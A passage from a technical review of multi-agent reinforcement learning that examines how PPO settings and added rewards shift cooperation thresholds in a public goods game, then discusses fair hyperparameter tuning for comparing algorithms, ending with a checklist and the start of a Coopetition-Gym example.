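PPO agents with unmodified payoffs behave as this predicts. In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang and colleagues ran PPO and MAPPO 50 times at each value of r. The populations defected at r = 4.9 and cooperated at r = 5.1. Results were mixed only at r = 5.0.

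The threshold also depends on the learning rule. Under the Fermi rule, an agent is more likely to copy a neighbour the more that neighbour's payoff exceeds its own. Cooperation survives from r = 3.7 because clusters of cooperators earn well and their neighbours copy them. At r = 4.4, the Fermi population settled at about 76% cooperation and the MAPPO population at zero. PPO reinforces an action according to the agent's own payoff, so a benefit to its neighbours affects learning only if they return it later.

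### Four sensitivity analyses

Four papers with overlapping authors tested how PPO's settings affect cooperation in this game. Each also proposes a way to get cooperation below r = 5:

- *PPO-ACT* (May 2025) trains agents at r = 5 for 1,000 iterations, then lowers r and continues for 9,000.
- Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TUC-PPO*, mix each agent's payoff with a team reward that only cooperators receive.
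- *MAPPO-LCR* (December 2025) adds a reward for every cooperator in the agent's own group, including the agent itself.
- Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LMFPPO-UBP*, fine each defector in proportion to its number of cooperating neighbours. LMFPPO, their version without fines, differs from plain PPO in what the agents observe.

| | PPO-ACT | TUC-PPO | MAPPO-LCR | LMFPPO-UBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
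| Learning rate | 0.001 or 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Discount factor, γ | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Value-loss weight, c_v | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Entropy weight, c_e | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 or 0.01 |
| Iterations | 1,000 + 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Settings with a reported effect | Learning rate, γ, c_v, c_e | c_e | c_e | c_e |
| Effect of a high c_e | Less cooperation | Cooperation needs a higher r | More cooperation below r = 5, less above | Cooperation starts at a lower r |

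All four use ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.95. In the column for LMFPPO-UBP, the sensitivity analysis covers the version without fines.

The double entries mark conflicts within a paper. The learning-rate test in *PPO-ACT* favours 0.001, but the summary of the best settings gives 0.01. *LMFPPO-UBP* lists an entropy weight of 0.001 in its set-up, then selects 0.01 for all later experiments after a sensitivity analysis. *MAPPO-LCR* also conflicts with TUC-PPO, to which it attributes five of its settings. Four of them match, but the entropy weight, the only setting that either paper found to matter, is a tenth of the TUC-PPO value.

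The signs in the published loss also make the experiment harder to rebuild. Yang and colleagues write the LMFPPO objective as the policy term plus the value error minus the entropy, and they maximise it. Taken literally, this would reward large value errors and penalise randomness. The reported effects look like those of an ordinary entropy bonus, so the code probably has the usual signs.

In *PPO-ACT*, neither ε nor λ had any effect within common ranges, a result Yang and colleagues leave for further investigation. Their printed procedure may explain it. In each iteration, all agents play one round, and the program then updates the network once. With one round per batch, the advantage contains only one temporal-difference error, so λ has no effect. With one gradient step per batch, clipping has no effect either. If the code follows that procedure, neither setting could have mattered at any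 value. The procedures for MAPPO-LCR and LMFPPO-UBP repeat the update on each batch, so ε could matter there, but they still collect one round at a time.

The best values reported in *PPO-ACT* are also uncertain. Yang and colleagues varied the settings only in the second phase, after pretraining. They tested the learning rate and discount factor (γ) with an entropy weight of 0.01, but used an entropy weight of 0.001 in the final configuration. They don't show that a learning rate of 0.001 and a γ of 0.96 are still best at that lower weight.

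Network design only partly explains why the papers' findings on c_v differ. MAPPO-LCR has separate policy and critic networks, so c_v should have little effect, as the earlier discussion of shared layers implies. PPO-ACT and TUC-PPO both share layers, but c_v affected the results in only one of them.

### How much cooperation the entropy weight should produce

With D = r − 5, the entropy formula derived earlier gives the probability that an agent cooperates once training has settled:

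```
p = 1 / (1 + exp( (5 − r) / c_e ))
```

| Entropy weight | r = 4.0 | r = 4.5 | r = 4.9 | r = 5.0 | r = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0.005% | 12% | 50% | 99.995% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 27% | 50% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 27% | 45% | 50% | 73% |

In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang and colleagues tried six weights from 0 to 0.5. Cooperation appeared below r = 5 once the weight exceeded 0.01, and it appeared at lower r as the weight rose further. Above r = 5, however, high weights kept the population from full cooperation.

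They explain the effect below r = 5 by arguing that extra randomness supplies more examples of cooperation, which help the policy leave a region dominated by defection. But with these payoffs, each sampled act of cooperation earns an agent less than defecting would have, so more samples should teach the agents to defect more reliably. The formula gives a simpler explanation, in which the agents still prefer to defect but the bonus rewards them for sometimes choosing at random. Greedy evaluation, in which agents always take their most probable action, would distinguish the two explanations. If the formula is right, cooperation below r = 5 should vanish under greedy evaluation.

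Some results in *LMFPPO-UBP* show more cooperation than the formula predicts. Yang and colleagues report that cooperation emerges at r = 4.6 with a weight of 0.05 and sustains itself at r = 4.5 with a weight of 0.1. For these settings, the formula predicts cooperation rates of 0.03% and 0.7%, or about 13 and 270 of the 40,000 agents. If "emerges" means that a visible share of the population cooperates, something outside the formula must have added to the randomness.

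Advantage normalisation could be part of the answer. It multiplies the effective entropy weight by the standard deviation s of the advantages, and in this game the neighbours' choices make payoffs vary a great deal. Twelve other agents affect an agent's payoff. Eight of them share two groups with it and four share one. If each cooperates half the time and the critic predicts none of the variation, then at r = 4.5:

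```
s = (4.5/5) · √( 0.25 · (8·2² + 4·1²) ) = 0.9 · 3 = 2.7
```

A weight of 0.1 then acts like 0.27, and the formula gives 14% cooperation instead of 0.7%. The higher rate would not last, because s shrinks as the population becomes more uniform, but an experimenter who stopped training early could still see it.

### Why a high entropy weight helps in two papers and hurts in two

The opposite signs in the table of settings may be consistent, because the entropy bonus pulls every policy towards choosing evenly between cooperation and defection. It increases cooperation where training would otherwise end in defection and reduces it where training would otherwise end in cooperation.

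The sweeps with unmodified payoffs, in *MAPPO-LCR* and *LMFPPO-UBP*, are of the first kind below r = 5. The other two sweeps began from conditions that already favoured cooperation, because PPO-ACT's agents had been pretrained at r = 5 and TUC-PPO's received the team reward. Yang and colleagues found that weights above 0.1 raised the r that TUC-PPO needs for full cooperation. They attribute this to noisy policy updates and distorted value estimates. A more direct explanation is that the size of the team reward depends on how many neighbours cooperate, so random defectors make cooperating less profitable for everyone around them.

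This reconciliation is an inference, since no paper ran the same sweep with and without its own addition. Training TUC-PPO and plain PPO with the same six entropy weights and the same seeds, at values of r from 3 to 6, would test it. If it is correct, the effect of entropy should change sign at about r = 5 for plain PPO and about r = 3.4 for TUC-PPO.

### What the added rewards do to the threshold

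An added reward changes what an agent gains by cooperating, so it moves the threshold even if the agents learn as before. Yang and colleagues give the local cooperation reward in MAPPO-LCR a weight of 3 and divide the number of cooperators by 4. An agent's own cooperation is therefore worth an extra 0.75, and the change in its payoff becomes r − 5 + 0.75, which is positive when r is above 4.25.

The measured threshold is slightly higher, between r = 4.3, where all 50 runs ended in defection, and r = 4.4, where all 50 ended in cooperation. The difference is small, but the results are too uniform for chance to explain it.

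A set of payoffs printed in *PPO-ACT* points to a possible cause. In a snapshot at r = 4, cooperators surrounded by cooperators earn 18.0, defectors earn up to 19.2, and each adjacent defector costs a cooperator 2.4. Under the published payoff rule these figures should be 15, 16 and 1.6. All three printed values are what results if the program counts the agent's own group twice, for six group payoffs instead of five:

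```
cooperator among cooperators:    6 · (4·5/5 − 1) = 18.0
defector among cooperators:      6 · (4·4/5)     = 19.2
loss per adjacent defector:      3 · (4/5)       =  2.4
```

Double counting leaves the basic threshold at 5, because cooperating changes the agent's payoff by 1.2·(r − 5), but it makes the temptation to defect 20% stronger relative to any added reward. If MAPPO-LCR has the same error, its threshold should be 5 − 0.75/1.2 = 4.375, between the highest r at which agents defected (4.3) and the lowest at which they cooperated (4.4). Readers can check the papers' public code to see how many groups the program adds up.

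The fines in *LMFPPO-UBP* give a second check. A defector pays p for each cooperating neighbour, so the incentive to cooperate grows with the number of neighbours who do. Over a wide range of r, both full cooperation and full defection are then stable, and the outcome depends on where the population starts. A newly initialised network chooses almost at random, so an agent begins with about two cooperating neighbours out of four. Cooperation should spread if it pays at that point:

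| Fine per cooperating neighbour, p | Reported lowest r with cooperation | Calculated, five groups (5 − 2p) | Calculated, own group twice (5 − 2p/1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.83 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.50 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.17 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.83 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.50 |
| 1.1 | 3.0, but none at 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.17 |

The version with double counting is closer in every row. For p = 0.5, the fit is even better in the 50-run experiment than in the table. The 95% confidence interval for cooperation is 12–36% at r = 4.1 and 44–72% at r = 4.2, so the halfway point is close to 4.17.

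The calculation also explains the odd last row. Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse at 3.1 to excessive punishment that distorts the payoffs. But 3.0 and 3.1 are both near the tipping point, where chance determines which of two stable outcomes a run reaches, so repeated runs might have produced both outcomes at each value.

The random first round also makes one robustness test easier than it sounds. Three of the papers report that their methods reach full cooperation from a grid of defectors. But the starting grid affects only what the agents observe in the first round, and their untrained networks then choose actions at random. In *LMFPPO-UBP*, cooperation jumped to about 55% from an all-defector grid at r = 4.0, then collapsed.

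In TUC-PPO, the team reward has a weight of roughly one half. A cooperator receives (r/5)·(N + 1) − 1 from it, where N is the number of cooperating neighbours, and a defector receives nothing. With double counting, cooperating pays from about r = 3.2 if all four neighbours cooperate and from about 3.9 if two do. The measured transition falls in this range:

| r | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
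| Cooperation, 95% interval over 50 runs | 0–16% | 3–21% | 44–72% | 76–96% | 94–102% |

(An upper limit above 100% is a sign that the usual interval formula does not suit such data.)

The table conflicts with the main comparison in *TUC-PPO*, which shows all agents cooperating within 20 iterations at r = 3.3. Runs nearly always end at 0% or 100% cooperation, so an average of 12% means that about six runs in 50 reached full cooperation. The main comparison shows a run that happened to be in this minority.

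TUC-PPO also has a constraint, a penalty added to the loss when the average team reward falls below 0.5. The printed formula for this penalty uses rewards the agents have already received and does not include the network weights, so its gradient is zero and it cannot change the policy. If the code matches the formula, the team reward alone moves the threshold.

*GRPO-GCC* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a fifth method from the same group, fits the pattern although it isn't standard PPO. It uses group relative policy optimization, which drops the critic and compares several sampled actions with each other. It multiplies a cooperator's payoff by 1 + g(1 − g), where g is the share of cooperators in the whole population. At r = 3.6 and g = 0.5, a cooperator earns 5.8 on average before the bonus. The bonus is 25% of that, or 1.45, just above the 1.4 an agent gives up by cooperating. At r = 3.5,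 the bonus is 1.38 and the agent gives up 1.5. Cooperation should therefore start at 3.6, as the paper reports.

The same arithmetic gives the level of cooperation. The bonus shrinks as g approaches 1, and at r = 3.6 it equals the cost again at about 85% cooperation, which is where the example population settled. But average cooperation over 50 runs at r = 3.6 was only 5–22%, so most runs must have moved toward defection instead.

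### What happens at exactly r = 5

At r = 5, an agent earns the same from cooperating as from defecting. The formula gives 50% cooperation for any positive entropy weight, but a weight of 0.01 pulls the population only weakly towards that value. Differences between agents' payoffs are entirely noise from their neighbours, so cooperation can drift far above or below 50%.

This is where Yang and colleagues report their most striking effect of a setting. For LMFPPO at r = 5, an entropy weight of 0.01 led to full cooperation and a weight of 0.001 to full defection. They explain that moderate exploration lets agents escape a poor local optimum. Yet the same paper gives two other results for LMFPPO at r = 5, in experiments that should also have used 0.01:

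| Experiment | Cooperation at r = 5 |
|---|---|
| Test of the entropy weight | 100% |
| Test of the fines, with the fine set to zero | 17.81% on average |
| Statistical comparison, 50 runs | 40–60% (95% interval) |

Three results this far apart from one configuration show that the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 could easily be chance.

Plain PPO at r = 5 appears in three of the papers, each time with 50 runs:

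| Paper | Listed c_e and learning rate | Cooperation, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TUC-PPO | 0.01 and 0.0001 | 38–66% |
| MAPPO-LCR | 0.001 and 0.001 | 35–50% |
| LMFPPO-UBP | 0.001 or 0.01, and 0.001 | 30–47% |

The intervals overlap between 38% and 47%, so the averages may well agree, but their widths differ and, for 50 runs, imply standard deviations of about 50, 27 and 30 percentage points. A standard deviation of 50 means that practically every run ended in full cooperation or full defection, as Yang and colleagues also describe. In the other two experiments, many runs must have ended with a mixture. The learning rate and entropy weight differ between the experiments, but no paper reports varying them separately at r = 5 with enough runs to identify the cause.

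Two claims about algorithms also depend on this one value of r. *LMFPPO-UBP* reports 40–60% cooperation with LMFPPO and 30–47% with plain PPO, and attributes the difference to LMFPPO's view of the neighbourhood. The gap is about 11 points, or 1.7 standard errors. LMFPPO's extra input is the average choice of an agent's four neighbours. The agent already observes how many of them cooperate, and the average is that number divided by four, so the input adds no new information.

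*MAPPO-LCR* presents MAPPO as more stable than PPO. At r = 5, MAPPO's cooperation averages 42.5% with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, and PPO's wider interval is centred on the same 42.5%. MAPPO's smaller spread is probably real, but it does not mean that its agents cooperate more. It could come from the central critic, as Yang and colleagues argue, or from policies that stayed closer to random choice over 1,000 iterations.

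The text and table in *GRPO-GCC* disagree about cooperation near the threshold. According to the text, GRPO without the added bonus never cooperates below r = 5 and always cooperates above it, so settings matter only at the threshold. But the table's 50-run intervals are 15–77% cooperation at r = 4.8 and 61–92% at r = 5.1.

### Pretraining and the step schedule

Unlike the methods that add rewards, PPO-ACT pretrains agents at r = 5 and then has them play with the original payoffs. Yang and colleagues report stable full cooperation at r = 4, even though each agent could gain at least 1 unit per round by defecting. With an entropy weight of 0.001, the formula rules out any cooperation.

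One possible explanation is that the agents almost never try defecting. PPO learns only from its latest batch. If pretraining has raised the probability of cooperating to 0.999999 when the neighbours cooperate, 40,000 agents would together produce one defection every 25 rounds on average. PPO would then have almost no examples from which to learn that defecting earns a higher reward. This would also explain why a higher entropy weight harmed cooperation in the second phase, since it makes agents try defecting more often.

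At r = 3, cooperation reached 100% for a few iterations and collapsed by iteration 27. The critic may have contributed to the collapse. In a cooperating population, the payoff per round is 20 in pretraining, 15 at r = 4 and 10 at r = 3. Until the critic adjusts, cooperating yields less than it predicts, and the shortfall is larger at r = 3, which could push agents to try defecting.

The learning-rate schedule makes late changes even less likely. PPO-ACT halves the rate every 1,000 iterations. In a run of 1,000 iterations, as in *TUC-PPO*, the same schedule does nothing, because the first halving comes when training is over. Over the 9,000 iterations of PPO-ACT's second phase, it has a large effect:

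| Iterations of the second phase | Rate, starting at 0.01 | Rate, starting at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 4,001 to 5,000 | 0.0006 | 0.00006 |
| 8,001 to 9,000 | 0.00004 | 0.000004 |

If the schedule continues from the first phase instead of restarting, all these rates are half as large. The rates over the whole phase add up to the same total as 2,000 iterations at the starting rate, and the last 1,000 iterations contribute 0.2% of that total. Cooperation that lasts to iteration 9,000 has therefore survived much less learning than 9,000 iterations at the starting rate would produce. The starting rate could be either 0.001 or 0.01, so the total is uncertain by a factor of ten.

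Cooperation at r = 4 could still depend on retaliation rather than on a habit that training has stopped changing. The agents observe how many of their neighbours cooperate, so a policy that answers defection with defection could make cooperating worthwhile over many rounds. An experimenter could test this by waiting until the population cooperates at r = 4, then making a random 1% of agents defect in each round while training continues at a constant learning rate. Cooperation should survive if it depends on retaliation, but if it is only a habit, it should collapse once the batches contain defectors who earn more.

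### Which claims hold up

The added rewards and fines do lower the threshold. Their effects appear in 50-run experiments over several values of r, and simple arithmetic predicts most of them to within 0.2. Whether they matter more than the entropy weight depends on their size:

| Change | Cooperation from about | Shift from r = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 0.1 | r = 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Entropy weight of 0.1, no added reward | r = 4.5 | 0.5 |
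| Local cooperation reward, weight 3 | r = 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Fine of 0.5 | r = 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Team reward | r = 3.6 | 1.4 |

The entropy weight of 0.1 thus shifts the reported point at which cooperation starts by nearly as much as the local reward and by more than the smallest fine. However, the entropy bonus mainly produces agents that cooperate occasionally, whereas whole populations cooperate with the three largest additions.

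These shifts are weak evidence for better learning, because plain PPO in the same comparisons is trained on different rewards. At r = 4.4, an agent that defects without the local reward and cooperates with it makes the higher-reward choice in both cases. Papers that add a reward could report the calculated threshold next to the measured one, so that the algorithm or its settings would only need to explain the difference between them.

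## What makes the tuning of compared algorithms fair?

The result of comparing two algorithms depends partly on how well each was tuned. In the StarCraft studies, retuning alone changed which algorithms performed best. Experimenters use four approaches to keep tuning from deciding the outcome, and each supports a different claim.

| Policy | What a higher score shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
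| Identical settings for all algorithms | The algorithm does better at those values | The values may suit only one algorithm |
| Library defaults for all | It does better without tuning, in that version of the library | Some defaults are better chosen than others |
| One search grid for all | It does better at its best point on that grid | The grid may miss the good values of one algorithm |
| Equal budgets, separate search spaces | It does better after equal effort | One search space may leave out an important setting |

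### Identical settings

Suppose two algorithms have these scores at two learning rates:

| Learning rate | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 90 | 65 |
| 0.00005 | 62 | 88 |

Giving two algorithms the same settings can favor one of them. With a learning rate of 0.0005 for both, algorithm A leads algorithm B by 25 points. With 0.00005 for both, B leads by 26. When each uses the rate that suits it better, A leads by 2. If researchers choose values that suit their new method and then run an older method with the same values, they have tuned only the new one.

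The same settings can also affect algorithms differently. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing*, Neelakanta Pillai Santha Kumari Amma (2026) used four algorithms to train three competing sellers to set prices, keeping settings identical wherever possible for fairness. MAPPO earned the highest average profit, 0.91, while MASAC, a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic, earned about zero.

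All four algorithms used a learning rate of 0.0003 and minibatches of 128 samples. But an episode lasts only 24 steps, so MAPPO's batch holds at most 72 samples from the three sellers, which is less than one minibatch. With four epochs per episode, MAPPO takes 1,600 gradient steps in a run of 400 episodes. The other algorithms update after every time step, which gives about 9,600. MASAC's ten runs all ended near zero profit, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its configuration probably did not work at all. A search over its settings could have shown whether the algorithm itself caused the failure.

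Bapoo and Nyirenda (2026) also call identical settings fair in *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning*. They trained groups of three, five or ten learners with three actor-critic algorithms other than PPO. In each group, the program merges the learners' proposed actions into one. Identical settings are a sensible control for the effect of group size, because nothing else should change, but they are a weaker basis for ranking the three algorithms.

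The single-learner baselines in that study came from earlier work and may not have run under the same conditions. On one task, a single soft actor-critic learner took 27 minutes to train, while a group of three took 18.

An ablation changes one component, such as MAPPO's value normalisation, to measure its effect, so every other setting should stay the same. The exception is when the component changes what another setting means. For example, removing advantage normalisation puts the entropy weight in units of reward, so a weight of 0.01 no longer gives a bonus of the same strength. Experimenters can then report two comparisons, one with the weight fixed and one with it retuned.

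However, an ablation does not replace a comparison with a tuned baseline. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) compares a new method, SRPO, with IPPO in a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, using an entropy weight of 0.001 for both. When agents play with partners from other runs (cross-play), IPPO's score falls much further than SRPO's. This is good evidence that SRPO helps at that weight. But in the full game, a weight fifty times higher almost closed IPPO's gap between self-play and cross-play, so a tuned IPPO might do as well as SRPO.

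### Library defaults

Using default settings takes no tuning effort and prevents an experimenter from adjusting the settings to favour one method. A comparison at defaults shows what users will get if they install a library and change nothing. It is weaker evidence about the algorithms themselves, because someone chose each default with particular tasks in mind.

The problem is greater when only some methods keep their defaults. Cardei and colleagues compared nine methods in their task-allocation game. For the value-based methods, they tried two learning rates and two exploration schedules on representative problem sizes. For the PPO methods and MAA2C, a related actor-critic method, they kept the configurations from the EPyMARL library.

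This imbalance favours the value-based methods, yet MAPPO or MAA2C had the highest average return in seven of the nine versions of the game. Unequal tuning cannot explain these leads, because MAPPO and MAA2C were tuned less, but many of the leads were too small to be reliable.

The results of the nine methods also vary less than their number suggests. In seven versions of the game, MAPPO and IPPO had the same average return to two decimal places. Every agent in this game sees the full state, so the two programs probably performed the same computation.

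### One grid for all

Tessera and colleagues tuned IPPO, MAPPO and HyperMARL, a method that uses an extra network to generate the agents' weights, over the same grid in their survival world. The grid had five learning rates and two values each for the clipping threshold, the number of epochs and the gradient limit. That makes 40 combinations per algorithm, or 200 runs with five seeds per combination.

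A shared grid stops experimenters from searching harder for one method, but it may not contain good values for every method. HyperMARL did best at the lowest learning rate on the grid, 0.0001, so an even lower rate might have been better. This does not undermine HyperMARL's first-place ranking, since a better rate would only have improved its results. For the three settings with only two values, experimenters could not tell from the search whether a better value lay outside the range. The entropy weight was not on the grid and stayed at 0.01.

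Settings outside the grid can also differ between algorithms. IPPO collected 65,536 time steps per batch and MAPPO 32,768. Both used the same number of epochs and minibatches, so in a billion time steps MAPPO took twice as many gradient steps, each on half as much data.

Algorithms with different kinds of settings cannot share a search grid. Tessera and colleagues gave the value-based method PQN-VDN a separate grid, ran three seeds per combination instead of five, and tuned it on the easy version of the task instead of the hard one. In this search they also compared two kinds of network with memory, the LSTM and the GRU, and the LSTM did much better. All the PPO methods used a GRU, and their grid did not include the LSTM.

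### Equal budgets, separate search spaces

The fourth policy best supports a claim that one algorithm is better than another, because it lets each have the settings it needs for the same tuning effort. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) followed it in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which tested algorithms in StarCraft-like battles against varied opponents. They tuned with a fixed budget of Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next settings to try based on the results so far. Their method, LEICA, won 59.5% of games against opponents it had not met in training, compared with 34.5% for MAPPO.

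Kim and colleagues list search values that allow 216 combinations for MAPPO, 144 for QMIX and at least 11,664 for LEICA, but they do not list the number of trials. Fifty trials, for example, would cover 23% of MAPPO's search space and 0.4% of LEICA's. This thinner coverage puts LEICA at a disadvantage, so it does not explain LEICA's lead. Wijesundara and colleagues addressed the same problem by giving methods with two trust-region parameters twice as many trials as methods with one.

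The choice of hyperparameters in a search space can matter more than the size of the space. The search space for QMIX covers the learning rate, rollout length, buffer size and target updates, but not the length of the exploration schedule, which greatly affected QMIX's results in tests by Hu and colleagues.

Experimenters also have to choose whether to measure the tuning budget in trials or in computing time. In two-player Hanabi, a full run of Off-Belief Learning takes about six times as long as a run of IPPO. Equal computing time therefore allows about six IPPO trials for each trial of Off-Belief Learning, while equal numbers of trials give Off-Belief Learning about six times the computing time. Either choice is defensible if the paper states it. The budget should also include the settings that researchers tried while developing their own method, because those trials are tuning too.

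### Why the best of twenty settings looks too good

Even an equal search exaggerates performance if the experimenter reports the scores from the search itself. Suppose that 20 settings are equally good, with a true average score of 70, and that single runs vary with a standard deviation of 10. The experimenter runs each setting with three seeds and reports the best average:

```
standard error of each average = 10 / √3          ≈ 5.8
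expected best of 20 averages   = 70 + 1.87 × 5.8  ≈ 81
```

The factor 1.87 is how many standard deviations the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean, on average. The 11 extra points are luck. The size of this selection bias depends on the number of settings and seeds:

| Settings tried | Best average, 3 seeds each | 5 seeds each | 10 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
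| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 76 | 75 | 73 |
| 20 | 81 | 78 | 76 |
| 100 | 84 | 81 | 78 |

With three seeds, a new method tuned over 20 settings would appear to score five points higher than a baseline tuned over four, even if the two were the same program.

The experimenter can remove the bias by rerunning the chosen setting with seeds that the search did not use and reporting only the new runs, whose expected average is 70 again. Ten new runs require a sixth as much computation as the 60 in the search. Pooling them with the three old runs would raise the expected average to about 72.5.

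Searching is still worthwhile when settings really differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 5, the winner of the same search scores 84 on average during the search, but its true score is about 76. The search gained 6 points, and testing the winner on fresh seeds keeps the experimenter from claiming 8 more.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, recommend using separate seeds for tuning and testing. They found in single-agent experiments that the best-looking settings can depend strongly on the tuning seeds. They also note that papers rarely report their tuning seeds, so readers cannot tell whether a published score includes lucky runs from tuning.

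Forkel and colleagues followed this practice when they trained new Hanabi runs with their chosen entropy weight. Luck can matter a great deal in Hanabi, where the same low-weight settings produced two very different cross-play scores.

### What should the search maximise?

Tuning for team score suits a claim about team score better than a claim about something else. Cardei and colleagues chose settings by return, although their study is about how agents coordinate. Among 121 pairs of methods whose returns were within 1% of each other, 31 differed at least twofold in how often agents chose the same task, so tuning for return leaves this behaviour largely to chance.

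Cross-play return is the natural tuning target for claims about new partners. Measuring it takes little extra compute because ten training runs already provide 45 pairings. Benintendi and colleagues tried a wide range of entropy weights for their IPPO baseline and looked at cross-play as well as self-play, which gave the baseline a real chance against their own method. A minimum self-play score, like the one Wolski and colleagues required before comparing variants, prevents the selection of agents that are compatible but play badly. The final test again needs new training runs, since tuning can also favour pairings that agreed by chance.

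In a social dilemma, tuning an algorithm to maximize the cooperation fraction can produce the conclusion the experiment is meant to test. In the public goods game at r = 4.5, the entropy formula gives 0% cooperation at a weight of 0.01 and 27% at 0.5. A search for the highest fraction would choose 0.5, although the agents still prefer to defect. Tuning for average payoff has the same effect, because average payoff is proportional to the cooperation fraction in this game.

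One solution is to tune in a setting where the best choice is clear. At r = 6, every agent gains by cooperating, and the formula gives 100% cooperation at a weight of 0.01 and 88% at 0.5. The experimenter would therefore choose the low weight and could keep it while lowering r.

### The 2022 review and later practice

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published since 2016. About a third gave no measure of uncertainty, and roughly a quarter did not report how they aggregated their results. Many omitted how often they tested the agents during training, or how many test runs they used. Around 40% of the papers from 2021 contained no ablation.

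QMIX was the most common algorithm in the review, and papers reported widely varying win rates for it on the same StarCraft maps. On MMM2, the game version and training length explained part of the variation. Differences remained even between papers that matched on both and on every other detail they reported.

Gorsane and colleagues also showed that the choice of maps can change a conclusion. They reanalysed the original SMAC data, which has five runs per algorithm on 14 maps, and confirmed that QMIX beat VDN. On a subset of six maps, two at each level of difficulty, the algorithms no longer differed in performance and VDN needed less experience. Researchers can therefore create a lead by picking maps after seeing the results, just as they can by reporting the best of many settings.

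The protocol they proposed has these defaults:

- ten training runs of 2 million time steps for each algorithm;
- 32 test episodes every 10,000 steps, with 95% confidence intervals;
- a final score from 320 new episodes with the best joint policy found during training;
- baselines tuned with the same compute budget;
- publication of all settings, implementation details, raw results and code.

The 320 new episodes serve a similar purpose to fresh seeds, because a policy that looked best in 32 episodes may have been lucky. The default training length is less neutral, because a short limit can favour algorithms that learn from less experience. MAPPO, for instance, needed longer training to do well on MMM2. Gorsane and colleagues chose 2 million steps partly to limit the compute that experiments need, and they recommend considering the compute used when interpreting results.

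The 2026 papers discussed above suggest that reporting has improved more than the practice of tuning algorithms equally. Neelakanta Pillai Santha Kumari Amma used ten runs, as did Bapoo and Nyirenda, in line with the protocol, and Kim and colleagues used eight per task. Three of the five studies list the values they searched, but two relied on identical settings, and one searched values for only some of its methods. Five papers are too few to show how common each practice is across the field.

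### When full tuning costs too much

Many researchers lack the computing time for a full search for every algorithm. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), an earlier version of the Hanabi study by Forkel and colleagues, reports that a five-player run takes over 100 hours to train on one graphics processor. Testing 20 settings with three seeds each would therefore take at least 6,000 hours for one algorithm.

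A tuning search can be small and still fair if every algorithm gets the same budget. Random or automated search makes better use of a small budget than a full grid, which needs 2,187 runs for seven settings with three values each. Eimer and colleagues gave three search methods a budget of ten full runs each, and these methods often matched or beat the best single run from sweeps of 125 runs per task.

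Such small searches can also fail. When Eimer and colleagues used random search to tune three settings of soft actor-critic on a pendulum task, the average penalty over five searches was 401 (lower is better), with a standard deviation of 363. The best run in their sweep had a penalty of 117. Repeating a search this small shows whether its result can be trusted.

Tuning one setting at a time takes even less compute, with 15 combinations instead of 2,187 in the example above. This works if the best value of one setting hardly depends on the others, as Eimer and colleagues found on two simple tasks. It is riskier for teams, since the best entropy weight in Hanabi depended strongly on λ. Tuning only the learning rate is also risky, because the most important PPO setting in Eimer and colleagues' experiments was the learning rate on one task, the clipping threshold on another and λ on a third.

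Researchers can also tune on a smaller task. Tessera and colleagues searched for settings in a version of their world with one level instead of nine. The best settings may change with task size, so checking two or three candidates on the full version is worthwhile.

Another way to save compute is to try many settings in short runs and continue only the best. This can discard good PPO settings, because PPO with a small clipping threshold learns slowly at first but may still give better final results. If the learning rate is annealed over each run, it also falls faster in a short run than at the start of a long one, so the two are not following the same schedule.

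Researchers without the resources for any of this can use the baseline's published settings for the same task and version, and tune the new method with a search no larger than the one that produced those settings. If that is also impossible, they can still make the narrower claim that one algorithm did better at the hyperparameter values listed in the paper.

### A checklist

- Decide what the comparison should show, and choose the tuning policy that fits.
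- Fix the tuning target before the search, and use the same one for every algorithm.
- Give each algorithm the same budget, state its unit, and count trials made during development.
- Publish each search space and the settings held fixed, and extend a range if the best value lies at its edge.
- Rerun every chosen configuration, including the baseline's, with fresh seeds, and report only those runs.
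- In an ablation, keep settings fixed, but also retune any whose meaning the change affects.
- If tuning was unequal, say which algorithm received less.

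## How can one test whether a cooperation result depends on the settings?

A direct test is to change a suspect setting and see whether the result persists. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, did this with IPPO in a game modelled on a joint venture between Samsung and Sony. Two agents each choose how much to invest and how much of the joint gains to take, on a scale from 0 to 1. In most versions of the game, IPPO agents ended up taking nothing.

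This looks like restraint but is more likely a failure to learn. In the published payoff formula, an agent's own taking p matters in two places, where g is the joint gain, α the agent's share of it, β the damage that taking does to it and η the reward for taking:

```
payoff             = … + α·g·(1 − β·average taking) + η·p·g
gain from more p   = g·(η − α·β/2)
```

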